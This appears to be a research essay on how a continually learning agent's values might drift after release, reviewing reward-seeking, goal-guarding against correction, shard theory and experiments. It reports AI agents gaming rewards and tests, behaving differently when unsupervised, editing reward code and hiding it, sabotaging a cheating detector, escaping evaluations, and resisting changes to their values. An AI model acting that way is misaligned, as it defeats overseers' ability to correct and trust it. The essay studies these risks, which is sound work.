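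These differences affect how easily developers can detect each kind of agent. In an "honest test", developers offer a system real control over its own training inside a sealed container and watch what it does. If it believes the offer, a reward-on-the-episode seeker should in theory set its reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to shelve it afterwards. An influence seeker would decline, because it wants to be deployed. If developers respond to failed tests by training against the behavior they caught, they may end up with an influence seeker, which the test would miss. A return-on-the-action seeker may be the least dangerous of the three, since no system could easily seize power in a single action.

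The honest test has an extra drawback with a brain-like agent, which learns from everything it does. If the agent took the offer, the test would give it the experience that raised the value of tampering from 0 to 1, so the developers would have to run the test on a copy and delete the copy afterwards. It is also unclear what an episode would be for an agent whose training never ends. Redwood Research considers a takeover much more plausible when a system regards its whole deployment as one episode, because otherwise it lacks the time to take over and collect the reward.

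### When varied training favours reward-seeking

Thorstad argued that broader training makes mistakes like valuing keys instead of chests less likely. *Physics of RL* (2026) gives a reason why it might make wanting reward more likely. If an agent trains in a shop, a clinic and a warehouse, trying to please customers helps only in the shop, while working out what the grader wants and supplying it helps in all three.

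The essay models this mathematically. In each attempt at a task, the agent either reasons about how its work will be graded or goes straight to the task. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score. The agent gets better at whichever it uses more, and part of what it learns in one environment carries over to similar ones. In a single environment, reasoning about the grader becomes the dominant approach if it starts out more successful or if the agent gets better at it much faster.

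Training in more environments favors the approach whose lessons carry over best between them. In the simulations, reasoning about the grader came to dominate as environments were added, as long as it gave some advantage on average and carried over at least as well as direct skill. The rarer this reasoning was at the start, the more environments it needed to dominate. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplied the number required by roughly the same factor.

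The essay supports this hypothesis with simulations but says not to take the details too seriously. Its model assumes, unrealistically, that improving at the task itself doesn't help an agent that also reasons about the grader. A commenter thought the model should also account for the effort of learning skills. If reasoning about the grader works only on top of ordinary competence in each environment, an agent might do better to work on competence instead. The essay proposes experiments on small language models to measure how well each approach generalizes, and reports that reward-seeking reasoning has already appeared in a trained model.

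An agent that keeps learning after release faces new tasks and new graders for as long as it works. If the model is right, this variety could keep increasing the pressure towards reward-seeking. The pressure would be weaker if the agent spent years in the same shop, where pleasing customers keeps earning it reward.

Stopping an agent from wanting reward wouldn't be enough to make it safe. A commenter on the essay imagined an agent that earns reward for its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. One version seizes control of its own reward signal. Another wants the heart rate, sleep and steps themselves rather than the signal, so it forces the user to exercise forever by threatening to kill them.

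## Would values learned in the training world last?

Suppose the shop agent leaves its training world with the values its makers intended. It likes satisfied customers, dislikes acting without permission, and has no interest in the grader. It then works in the real shop for ten years. Byrnes's starting guess is that by the end, its time in the training world would hardly matter. He argues that the makers of a continual learner choose only its childhood environment, because the real world, which nobody designs, is also part of its training environment.

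He compares the makers to parents, who can often shape how a child behaves while she lives at home. Then she moves to a distant city and finds over the years that other habits and beliefs suit her better, even if her parents disapprove. Similarly, the agent would settle into whatever suited its reward function and its new surroundings.

### How fast an upbringing fades

The update rule gives a rough idea of the speed, since at a learning rate of 0.1 each experience leaves nine tenths of the gap between the estimate and the reward. Suppose the agent learned to phone suppliers before changing an order, and values this at 6 because simulated suppliers always complained otherwise. Real suppliers don't care, so the call now earns 1. After *n* calls, the agent values phoning at

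1 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ

After 22 calls, less than a tenth of the original gap is left. The remaining gap depends on the number of relevant experiences, not the time that has passed. A value the agent acts on daily could mostly disappear within a month, while one it never acts on could last for decades, unless changes spread to it from similar actions.

In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), Byrnes compares the view that people keep learning from reward all their lives with the view that they learn as children and then get stuck. He thinks the first usually fits better, because people change jobs, cities and partners, and so try out many ways of behaving. He also points to rapid changes in whole cultures, such as American opinion on gay marriage. But he accepts that some things stick, including regional accents and some childhood phobias. A commenter added that there may be too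 many ways of living for anyone to explore in one lifetime, and that parents influence where a child starts exploring.

### What twins and adopted children show

Byrnes's main evidence comes from behaviour genetics, which he reviews in *Heritability* (2025). Researchers in this field divide the differences between people into three parts. *A* is the part due to genes. *C*, the shared environment, is whatever makes children from the same home more alike. *E* is everything else, including luck and measurement error. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so the simplest method needs only the correlation between identical twins, *r*ᵢ, and between fraternal twins, *r*ₓ:

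*A* = 2(*r*ᵢ − *r*ₓ)

*C* = 2*r*ₓ − *r*ᵢ

*E* = 1 − *r*ᵢ

If identical twins' scores on a personality test correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' at 0.25, *A* is 0.5, *C* is 0 and *E* is 0.5. Studies of adults in rich countries find roughly these numbers for many traits.

The method assumes that the effects of genes add up. If some genes matter only in combination, fraternal twins will be less alike than the method predicts, because they share only about a quarter of all pairs of genes. A fraternal correlation of 0.2 would give a *C* of −0.1, which is impossible, and a smaller error of the same kind could hide a real effect of the home.

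Adoption studies don't have this problem, and they also tend to find that *C* is close to zero for adult personality. As adults, adoptive siblings are hardly more alike than strangers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth* reports that identical twins raised apart correlate about as strongly as identical twins raised together.

The evidence most directly relevant to the agent is that *C* tends to be larger when researchers measure a trait in childhood rather than adulthood. The home seems to have an influence that fades with age.

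But these studies mostly compare ordinary middle-class families. Something every family in a study does could affect the children enormously and still add nothing to *C*, because it would create no differences between them. *Heritability* accepts that severe neglect can do lasting damage, and that adoption from a very poor country into a rich one raises adult IQ. A simulated shop is less like an ordinary home than any home in these studies, so the studies can't rule out that it would have a permanent effect.

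*C* also leaves out some of what parents do. As Scientific American's *There Is No Nature–Nurture War* explains, parenting that makes siblings differ counts towards *E*. If a father encourages one daughter and discourages the other, his influence doesn't appear in *C*. Byrnes answers that researchers who have measured such differences in treatment have found no effect they could distinguish from zero. Those measurements would still miss an effect that took a different form in every child.

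Upbringing has lasting effects on religion and on which political party people support, though much less on how liberal or conservative they are. Byrnes thinks it can also make people aware of possibilities they would otherwise never consider. An American adult has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of living in Churubusco, Indiana. Somebody who grew up there is much more likely to live there, because she knows the town exists and what living there would be like. Upbringing doesn't have this effect on lying, because everyone tries lying sooner or later and finds out whether it suits them.

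If the same holds for the agent, training would have the greatest lasting effect on how it values things it would otherwise never come across, such as an obscure way of arranging shelves. Training would have the least effect on how the agent responds to temptations it was bound to meet anyway, which its makers care about more.

Unlike parents, though, the makers of a brain-like agent write its reward function. Byrnes points out that a child might enjoy thinking defiant thoughts 3,000 times a day, while her parents praise her a few times a day and can't see what she is thinking. Some of what parents try to teach may therefore never take hold, which is different from fading later. If the agent's makers rewarded the right things in the real shop, it wouldn't matter much that its upbringing faded.

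This is also why Byrnes doubts that raising the agent in a loving human family would be enough. People have tried that with wolves and chimpanzees, sometimes with terrible injuries as a result. Affection makes a creature kind only if its innate drives respond to affection that way. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing might work if the agent's makers first built in something like human social drives, but it would be slow because the agent would have to keep waiting for people to answer. Without those waits, he guesses, it might run a thousand times faster than a brain and get through twenty years of experience in a week.

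### Why early values might survive

Byrnes calls his starting guess oversimplified. People raised in different cultures often keep different ideas of a good life. Perhaps they would all converge on whatever suited them best if they had unlimited time, but their time is limited, and Byrnes expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly. After five calls to suppliers, 59% of the gap from training remains. If the agent signs a twenty-year contract with one of them that week, the contract will still be in force after the value that led the agent to sign it has faded.

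The agent could also protect its values directly. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes suggests that it might lower its own learning rate, build a successor that updates its desires differently, or give itself a way to inspect each update and undo it. People have no comparable options because brain surgery is much harder than editing code.

The shop agent couldn't do any of this from inside the simulation. An account on the right server might let it, so the same release that exposed its values to new rewards could also give it the means to stop them from changing. Which values it kept would then depend on whether it got access to its own code before the new rewards changed them. An agent that got access in the first month might preserve the values from its training, while one that got access in the fifth year might preserve whatever the shop had taught it by then. Byrnes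 calls this path-dependence, and notes that the result might even depend on the random numbers the makers used to start training.

### The cigarette nobody tries

Byrnes has always avoided smoking because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means avoiding a situation because the reward there would change what one wants. Smoking might produce a high reward under his reward function, but his value function isn't updated to reflect that because he never smokes.

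The agent could protect itself this way only if it saw the change coming. Byrnes knows what cigarettes do because millions of other people smoked first, but the shop agent may have no such examples to learn from. It couldn't tell from its first unapproved discount that, after eleven had gone unnoticed, it might no longer mind breaking rules.

The agent also needs to be able to avoid experiences that would change its values. It can stay off the server, but it can't avoid its customers, who supply most of its reward. If they rewarded flattery more than good advice, the agent would gradually learn that flattery works better, unless it gave up its job.

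Whether the makers would welcome such avoidance depends on which values it protects. If an agent likes honest work, staying off the server preserves a value the makers want. But an agent that already likes unnoticed discounts might avoid the situations in which the makers could correct it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses a more negative term, "exploration hacking", for a similar idea.

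### Guarding a goal

An agent with long-range goals has a general reason to resist changes to them. Suppose it can work as usual today, which its present values score at 6, or try something new that they score at 10. It foresees that the new experience would change its desires, and that it would then spend every later day on things its present values score at 0. Trying it gains 4 today and loses

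6(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 6γ/(1 − γ)

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the agent would lose 54 to gain 4, so it refuses. With γ at 0.3, it would lose only about 2.6 for the same gain, so it accepts. The break-even point is γ = 0.4. A higher γ makes the agent care more about the future, so it loses more by changing what it will want.

Byrnes imagines a man halfway through a years-long project to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. The man would refuse, because he wants the project to succeed and it would suffer if he stopped caring. Byrnes thinks we should expect AGIs to behave like this man by default, and refers to a 2016 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that an AGI without any desires about the future wouldn't be much use.

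Byrnes also warns that the argument is not conclusive, because an agent can have other desires. In the example above, if the agent valued letting its owner correct it at more than 50, it would accept the change. People show that such a mixture of desires is possible. Some young radicals tell their friends to shoot them if they ever turn conservative, but plenty of people look back over several decades and are glad that their desires changed. He admits that a cynic would call this gladness a rationalisation, since these people had no choice about the change.

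An agent that wants to protect its goals may also fail to do so. It may have no access to its own code, or its goals may change too gradually for it to notice. The argument shows only that an agent has a motive to protect its goals, provided it plans far enough ahead and judges the future by its present values.

### Values tied to situations

The agent's values could also survive without having any effect. This possibility comes from shard theory, which Alex Turner helped develop. In this theory, an agent's values are a collection of learned influences, called shards, each of which affects decisions mainly in the kinds of situation that formed it. For example, a fondness for sweets may affect what someone does in a sweetshop but not at a funeral.

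If the theory is right, the agent's reluctance to act without permission might depend on things that were always present in the simulation, such as an overseer and a request form. Nothing would trigger that reluctance in a negotiation with a landlord, where there is no form. The agent would behave as if it had lost the value, even though the value had not changed. Back in the simulation, it would be as scrupulous as before, and its makers might wrongly conclude that there was no problem.

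The theory also suggests how an agent could cause its own values to drift. In one of Turner's examples from 2022, Alice likes Rick, and Rick would like her better if she shared his religion. She starts going to church, finds it rewarding, comes to value religion for itself and finally converts, which fulfills her wish to please Rick. The plan works best if she never thinks of it as a plan to convert, because if she did, her other values might lead her to refuse. An agent that protects its goals as a whole can therefore still lose some of them by acting on another.

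Turner also proposed a defence for a kidnapped person whose captor tries to corrupt his values with rewards. The captive could concentrate on something he already values when the reward arrives, so that the reward strengthens that value instead. A commenter objected that the captive would have to detach his thoughts from reality for as long as the reward lasts. The defence might work if such attacks were rare and predictable, but the shop agent gets rewards all day and has to pay attention to its work.

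In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner describes how developers might build an AI that makes a great many diamonds, a stand-in for something harder to define. In his account, the developers get the AI to value diamonds early in training, and they have to protect that value only until the AI is capable enough to manage its own value drift. The AI then takes over the world and locks the value in.

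*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* objects that only a few of the AI's many shards would concern diamonds, and that Turner gives no reason why those should win once the AI reflects on what it wants. For example, a person may greatly enjoy mocking his opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet the unease might be what remains after reflection. Turner answered that he addresses this in his sections on preventing drift and on a bargain between shards. He thought the plan was more likely to fail at an earlier step, with the diamond shard never forming properly. He later added that he wasn't describing an AI that cared only about diamonds, which he thinks would be extremely hard to build.

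*Value drift threat models* similarly describes an AI with a thousand shards, one of which happens to be care for humans. The other shards would still fit together in a way that once served whatever its training measured, so the one good shard wouldn't make the AI safe. A comment on that essay adds that a rapid, permanent change of surroundings is enough to cause drift, even in an AI with good values, until it becomes smart enough to anticipate the problem. An agent's release from its training world is such a change. All of this is theory, and Turner and his critic disagree about what reflection would do to a kind of mind nobody has built.

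### Could the makers freeze the values?

The makers themselves could try to protect the agent's values. They could find a concept such as "human flourishing" in the agent's world model, make the agent strongly desire it, and alter the learning process so that this desire could never fade and no other could rival it. The agent could keep learning in every other respect, whereas Byrnes considers stopping all updates too crude.

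Byrnes has become more pessimistic about this idea since he proposed a version of it in 2023. A concept is a loose bundle of associations, and the bundle changes as the agent learns. Suppose the makers of the shop agent permanently fixed a high value on satisfied customers. Ten years later, most orders come from other companies' buying software. The fixed value no longer settles what the agent should do, because the agent has to decide whether a program can be satisfied and whether the person who owns it is the customer.

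A person in that position would imagine the possibilities and notice how she felt about each. Byrnes thinks this makes "flourishing" seem a more reliable guide than it is. When people ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they are largely asking whether it seems good to them, and their innate drives help determine the answer. An agent without those drives would have only the bundle. It might form a preference almost at random, dislike every unfamiliar option and do nothing, or replace the old concept with new ones it didn't care about.

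A commenter on the essay doubted that the agent would be so helpless, because Anthropic's Claude models can already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from text and training. Byrnes had argued in a footnote that such cases aren't truly unfamiliar to a language model, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it. Neither point settles how a brain-like agent would cope, and Byrnes admits that he has no crisp argument for expecting blatant failures.

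Some researchers hope to find a concept precise enough to keep its meaning no matter how much the agent learns. Byrnes doesn't think the search is obviously doomed, but he knows of no concept that is precise, safe for a powerful agent to pursue single-mindedly, and useful for protecting the world against other dangerous AIs.

### Byrnes's two dilemmas

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes frames these difficulties as two dilemmas. He calls one the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose the makers have a system that labels actions as honest or dishonest, and the agent's gut reactions learn from the labels. If that learning never stops, new technology will eventually create situations in which the labels no longer match what the makers meant, and the agent will learn the errors. If the learning stops, the agent's understanding of the world will still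 change, and its old reactions will no longer mean what they used to.

The "value drift dilemma" concerns whether to lock in particular values, such as the belief that torture is bad. If the agent's makers don't lock in such a value, they can't predict what the agent will want after radical changes in technology and understanding. If they do, they rule out moral growth and make the agent brittle. Few people today would object to locking in the belief that torture is bad, but makers in 1700 might have locked in an acceptance of slavery.

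Byrnes finds all four choices unacceptable. He describes how he kept rejecting one approach, then rejecting its opposite too. He eventually decided that this couldn't prove that the problem has no solution, because humanity would face both dilemmas even if AGI were impossible. If he has to choose, he leans towards continued updating and towards leaving values open.

His main reason is that people already live this way. He also thinks an AGI could use foresight to preserve the values that mattered to it. Under the plan he currently favours, the AGI would mostly study the risks from advanced AI and discuss them with people, which would postpone some of the upheaval until it was already helping with the problem. He concedes that hard thinking about philosophy could overturn the AGI's concepts without new technology.

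The comparison with people is only partly reassuring. Human values drift in billions of people at once, and few of them can impose the result on everyone else, whereas a single powerful agent might. Byrnes expects such an agent to have more foresight than a culture, which mostly drifts without anybody planning it. But the agent would use its foresight to protect whatever values it had when it started planning ahead. Leaving its values open would therefore let it decide which ones to keep, and good values would have to last until then. At the learning rate used for the calls to suppliers, a value that the agent acted on once a day, and that the real shop didn't reward, would take about three weeks to lose nine tenths of the strength it gained in training.

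## What have experiments with artificial learners shown, and how could drift be tested?

A figure like three weeks depends on an invented learning rate. To measure how fast values drift, researchers would have to give one agent new options while it kept learning, then check whether it wanted different things. None of the experiments described here does all of that, even with a simple agent, but several do part of it.

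### Agents that know when nobody is watching

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small test worlds in which an agent moves around a grid one square at a time. In the world most like the shop, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A short route crosses a yellow square, and a longer route goes round it. A supervisor is present in half the episodes, and only then does the agent lose 30 points for stepping on the yellow square. The agent can always see whether the supervisor is there. The researchers wanted it to avoid the square every time, so they also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that subtracts the 30 points whether or not the supervisor is present.

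*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which reused the task, reports that the long route earns a total of 41 points. Cheating by taking the short route earns 47 without the supervisor, 6 more than the long route, and 17 with her, 24 fewer.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training from 20 random starting points and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Both programs learned to take the short route when the supervisor was absent. The researchers expected this, because neither program could take the hidden score into account.

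The agent gains by cheating here only because it can see whether the supervisor is present. If it couldn't, the short route would earn 32 on average, less than the long route. Cheating would then be worthwhile only if the supervisor were there less than one time in five, the same break-even point as for the unapproved discounts. Leike and colleagues therefore suggest random inspections, which would keep the agent off the yellow square without giving it any other reason to avoid it.

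The agent met both kinds of episode from the start, so its options didn't grow during the experiment. The result shows that a behaviorist reward can produce behavior that depends on supervision, but not that a well-behaved agent got worse.

Another of the worlds allows a simple form of reward tampering. The agent earns reward for each tomato plant that looks watered, and stepping on one square puts a bucket over its head, which makes every plant look watered. Both programs learned to use the bucket. Neither plans with a world model, so they must have found it by trial and error, as an agent might come across the grader while clearing old files.

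The learning rule also affected what the programs did. In one world, the agent could drink whisky for 5 extra points. After that, 90% of its moves were random, and it struggled to reach a gold coin worth 50. The usual version of Rainbow drank the whisky because it judged each choice as if it would act perfectly afterwards. A version that learned from what it actually did afterwards learned to avoid the whisky. So a simple learner can learn to avoid a harmful change to itself, but this one learned by experiencing the change, unlike Byrnes, who has never smoked.

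One experiment did move the agents to new surroundings. They learned to cross a bridge over lava, and then the researchers shifted the bridge by one square. In the new layout, Rainbow scored −72.5 on average and A2C scored −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for a whole episode. Their values hadn't changed, but what they had learned no longer suited the layout.

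### More capable agents with the same flawed reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied what happens when agents become better at pursuing a slightly wrong reward. They used four simulations: road traffic, a government's response to COVID, insulin doses for a person with diabetes, and the video game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed reward functions, trained agents on them, and scored each agent on the aim its reward function stood in for.

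In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The aim was short journeys, but the agent earned reward for a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks let their cars merge, while those with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the passengers in the stopped cars made no progress.

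Performance on the real aim fell in five of the nine cases. The flaw in the reward function did not lower it in the other four. In four of the five cases where performance fell, it fell suddenly once the network reached a certain size. These sudden drops would have been hard to predict from earlier behaviour, like the shop agent's switch from asking for goods to taking them.

A larger network mostly gives an agent more skill, but another of the traffic experiments changed the available actions directly. The researchers rounded the agent's chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, then made that number smaller to give the agent finer control. The agent's reward stayed about the same, but its performance on the real aim got worse. A wider choice of actions can therefore do harm that doesn't show up in the agent's reward.

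But each of these agents learned from scratch with its own set of actions, so comparing them can't show how one agent changes when it gains options later.

The researchers also varied how long an agent trained on Riverraid while its options stayed the same, using a reward function that gave too little weight to smooth flying. Longer training improved the agent's real performance at first and then harmed it. This fits Byrnes's argument that continued learning pulls an agent towards its reward function, including the function's mistakes. When the reward function instead rewarded surviving without shooting, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game continued.

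### Adding options while one agent learns

Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, gave an agent new options while it kept learning. They divided the possible actions at random into five equal groups. The agent began with one group and gained the others one at a time, while the reward function stayed fixed. In one task it had to reach a goal in a maze, eventually with 256 possible moves. In two others it recommended items to simulated users, from a full set of 1,498 tutorials in one and 1,843 software tools in the other. The researchers had modelled the users' behaviour on records of real clicks.

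Some agents started from scratch whenever new actions arrived. Others kept everything they had learned and had the new actions added to their list, which preserved their old behaviour well, but they made poor use of the new actions. The best method first learned which actions had similar effects and then learned when to use them, and one version did almost twice as well as either alternative. An agent that carries on as before when its options grow may therefore be slow to learn how to use the new options, rather than avoiding them because of its values.

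Chandak and colleagues also proved a limit on how much new actions can matter:

*V*(all actions) − *V*(present actions) ≤ γρε*R*ₘₐₓ/(1 − γ)²

The left side is the extra reward a perfect agent could earn if it had every action that might ever appear. *R*ₘₐₓ is the largest possible single reward, ε is the widest gap between neighbouring actions the agent already has, and ρ measures how quickly results change as actions become less alike. With γ at 0.9, *R*ₘₐₓ at 1 and ρε at 0.01, the missing actions could add at most 0.9 to a total reward that can't exceed 10. For example, a shop agent that can already order 500 kinds of umbrella gains little from being able to order one more.

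When an agent leaves its training world, however, some of its new actions may be unlike anything it has done before. Chandak and colleagues don't expect their method to work well on such actions.

Their experiment also measured how much reward the agent earned, so it provides no evidence about changes in values. The reward depended only on the situation the agent reached, so no action could be wrong in itself. The researchers never took any actions away, which would be necessary to tell whether the agent's values had changed or it only had more options.

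### From small cheats to larger ones

For Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward by cheating. In the first, it could agree with users' political views, and in a later one it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. They then tested the model on a task that was not in its training, where it had access to the code that controlled its reward. It edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also altered tests that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on the earlier tasks made no attempt to edit its reward in 100,000 trials. Training the first model not to flatter users made the tampering rarer but didn't eliminate it.

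The model's opportunities grew with each task, and it kept learning until the last one. It had never earned reward for editing its reward, so the tendency to cheat must have spread from the earlier tasks. But it edited its reward very rarely, and it may have been continuing a familiar pattern rather than acting to get more reward.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found a wider spread of bad behavior. They gave a language model documents describing ways to fool automatic tests of computer code, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a tool for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still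 misbehaved when working on tasks as an agent.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks reduced the problem. The model still cheated, but its wider misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The warehouse example, in which taking goods also made reading a private file more attractive, suggests a reason. If the owner had allowed the agent to take goods, the same reward for taking them would not have changed its score for acting without permission. The makers of a brain-like agent could use this remedy only for tricks they knew about in advance, and an agent released into the world will find others.

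The documents in that experiment described new options, and the training made the model better at using those options. The change appeared across many kinds of task and partly survived later training, so it is closer to value drift than anything in the earlier experiments. But a language model has no separate value function that researchers could inspect, and this one had stopped learning by the time they tested it.

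Training can also spread harmless habits. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, mention a model that earned reward for a "nerdy" personality and began to talk about goblins more often. Cursor's Composer, which learned to issue broken commands to avoid a penalty, is closer to a continually learning agent in one respect, because its training draws on real use. Neither example includes a test of whether the system's values had changed.

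### When agents get out of a test

In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. The testers had meant to isolate the agents. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

These agents had a larger option set than the testers intended. The testers thought the agents couldn't reach outside systems, so they were wrong about *P*, the actions the world permits. METR judged that the OpenAI agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. An agent that had always wanted a high score could have done the same as soon as it found a way out. A test for value drift would have had to compare the same agents' choices before and after they found the way out, with the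 way out closed.

Leaks like these also make it harder to test values, because researchers may attribute a change in behaviour to the options they added, when the agent was responding to one they didn't know about.

### Raising agents in a sealed world

Jake Cannell proposes a more ambitious test in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). Like Byrnes, he expects AGI to resemble the brain. He wants developers to raise groups of agents inside simulations without the agents knowing it. A typical world would have magic instead of technology, so the agents would have no concept of a computer and would be unlikely to suspect that they were living in one.

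Human judges would watch the agents, read their thoughts, and score how much each one acted to benefit others. The agents would never receive the scores, so they couldn't learn to please the judges.

Cannell's plan gives an agent more options as it develops. One agent would eventually gain enough magic to rule its world. It could then either sacrifice its own life to bring all the others back to life and give them lasting power, or keep power for ever at their expense. The developers could also copy the other agents out of several such worlds and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

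Cannell expects an agent's test scores to rise and fall as it develops. In his design, the agent begins with a selfish drive to gain knowledge and influence, and comes to care about others as it learns to understand them. A low early score might therefore be normal. Developers would need many tests, including some after the agent had become powerful.

Cannell also worries about religion, because an agent that expected judgement after death would have a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges couldn't tell how it would behave without that belief. In the shop, this would be like testing the agent's honesty while it thought the overseer could see everything. He would therefore design worlds whose religions offer no reward for kindness.

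One reviewer liked the idea but doubted that a simulation could be both realistic enough and safely sealed. A simulated village might expose a psychopath, but it wouldn't show how an agent treats outsiders. The agent might also be less ambitious in a world that seemed to contain few resources than it would be in ours. Cannell replied that developers could add large populations of simple characters with little computation, as video games do. He also said that an agent that conquers the world should be judged by how it uses its power afterwards, since a well-meaning agent might take over to stop a worse one.

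The sealed world is limited as a test of drift because, without computers, it contains no grader for the agent to alter. Its designers would have to invent a magical equivalent and hope that the agent would treat a real grader the same way. Cannell also mainly wants to test designs rather than individual agents. Once a design passed, developers would use it to train a new agent outside the simulation. That agent would have a different upbringing, and its values might differ too.

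Byrnes expects very powerful systems to recognise staged temptations, though Cannell's agents might not, because they would know so little about the world outside the simulation. But Byrnes also argues that the makers of a continual learner control only its childhood, and that doubt about testing applies here too. Even if an agent made the generous choice at the end of the simulation, real rewards would continue to change its values once it left.

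### Testing the path a learner takes

Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a continual learner needs a different kind of evaluation. They describe a system by its internal state, which includes its memories and weights. A continual learner's state keeps changing with experience, so a test at release measures only the first point on its trajectory.

They propose running many copies of the system through long sequences of experience before release. Evaluators would script some sequences, use simulated users who react to the system in others, and sometimes let the system choose what to do next. At regular intervals they would pause its learning, measure its capabilities and tendencies, and then let it continue. They would use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a released copy will change. The plan also separates the system's tools and permissions from its tendencies, much like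 the distinction between an option set and learned values.

Forecasting could fail if small differences between copies grow large. Suppose two copies of the shop agent always pick the action they value most. Both value asking for goods at 6, but one values taking them at 5.9 and the other at 6.1. The first never tries taking, so its estimate stays at 5.9. The second takes the goods, earns 10 each time, and values taking at 9.53 after 20 tries. If every copy in the sandbox had started with taking valued at 5.9, the evaluators would never have seen a copy take the goods.

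One pair of copies that separates like this shows that the problem exists, but no number of well-behaved copies can rule it out, because some untried sequence of experiences might still produce a bad result. Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers could reduce the problem by choosing learning rules under which differences shrink, by limiting how much a system learns between tests, and by pausing or undoing its learning when the forecasts stop working. They note that curiosity reveals more of the paths a system could take but also makes its path harder to predict. A brain-like agent with a curiosity drive would have this problem.

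Chan points out that a system might adapt to tests that developers repeat, especially if the tests become part of the feedback it learns from. Developers could avoid this by pausing learning in copies of the system, testing those copies and then discarding them.

Chan also suggests checking whether a system is consistent, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should treat traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. The shop agent should treat an unapproved discount the same way whether or not the overseer can see it. A2C and Rainbow would both have failed this kind of test in the gridworld.

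### A staged test for drift

An experiment could combine these ideas to test drift directly. The developers would copy the shop agent as it left its training world and divide the copies into four groups. Two groups would receive new options in stages: first the login that opens the warehouse, then a bank account, and finally access to the ratings database. The other two would do the same work for the same time without these options. In each pair, the developers would let one group's values keep updating and hold the other's fixed. All the copies would keep learning about the world.

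The developers would have to tell the copies about each new option and make each stage long enough for a new preference to form. The agent that rarely explored needed about 450 decisions before it preferred taking goods, so a stage of 300 would usually end too soon.

After the last stage, the developers would withdraw the options, make sure the agents knew they were gone, suspend their learning, and offer them choices that had been available from the beginning. The private file would be a good choice to include because, in the example with shared features, long practice at taking goods reversed the agent's preference for asking before reading the file. Offering the file could therefore reveal a change that the agent could not show at the warehouse once somebody had repaired the lock.

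Suppose these were the shares of copies that read the file without asking:

| | New options | No new options |
|---|---|---|
| Values kept updating | 60% | 15% |
| Values held fixed | 5% | 5% |

These invented results would be good evidence of drift. Ordinary work raised the share from 5% to 15% when values could update, so 10 points of the change did not come from the new options. The new options account for the other 45 points, and they had this effect only on agents whose values could change.

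If both groups with new options broke rules while they had those options, but only 5% of each read the file afterwards, the agents probably had the same values as before and more ways to act on them. If 60% of the copies with fixed values also read the file, a change in beliefs would be more likely. They might have learned, for example, that nobody checks who opens it. The developers could correct that belief and offer the choice again.

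Researchers could then let the agent resume learning without the new options, to see whether its old choices returned. In the example with shared features, ordinary requests for goods wouldn't bring the old choices back.

The test would need many copies. If one copy in 100 drifted badly, the developers would need about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one that did. If the rate were as low as in Denison and colleagues' experiment, where the model edited its reward about once in 730 trials, they would need nearly 2,200.

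It would take less work to watch a released agent for behaviour that differs from that of a trusted earlier copy. Pan and colleagues tried something similar with their traffic and COVID agents, using differences between each agent's actions and those of a smaller, trusted agent to detect bad behaviour. Some detectors worked well on some tasks, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

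The comparison between fixed and changing values would also be imperfect. Copies with fixed values might never try the lock, and so never learn what the other copies learn about the warehouse. The developers could reduce this gap in knowledge by showing the fixed-value copies records of what the others experienced. Today's language models present a larger obstacle. A brain-like agent would keep knowledge and tendencies in separate parts, but a language model's weights store them together, and nobody knows how to update one while holding the other fixed.

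Withdrawing the options would still not reveal a taste that only those options could satisfy. To detect such a taste, the developers could briefly give all four groups the new options while their learning was suspended. They could then compare what the original values lead to, in agents that had never had the options, with what the present values lead to, in agents with long experience of them.

Researchers can already run a small version of this comparison, because Leike and colleagues released their gridworlds publicly. Suppose they train an agent with the supervisor always present, and it learns to attribute half the 30-point penalty to the yellow square and half to her presence. If they then pause its learning and remove her, it expects 32 points from the short route and 41 from the long one, so it takes the long one. A second copy that has trained without her expects 47 from the short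 route and takes it. If the supervisor returned for good, both copies would choose the long route, and their behaviour would not reveal the difference between them.

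## What happens to people who gain power, wealth or freedom from sanctions?

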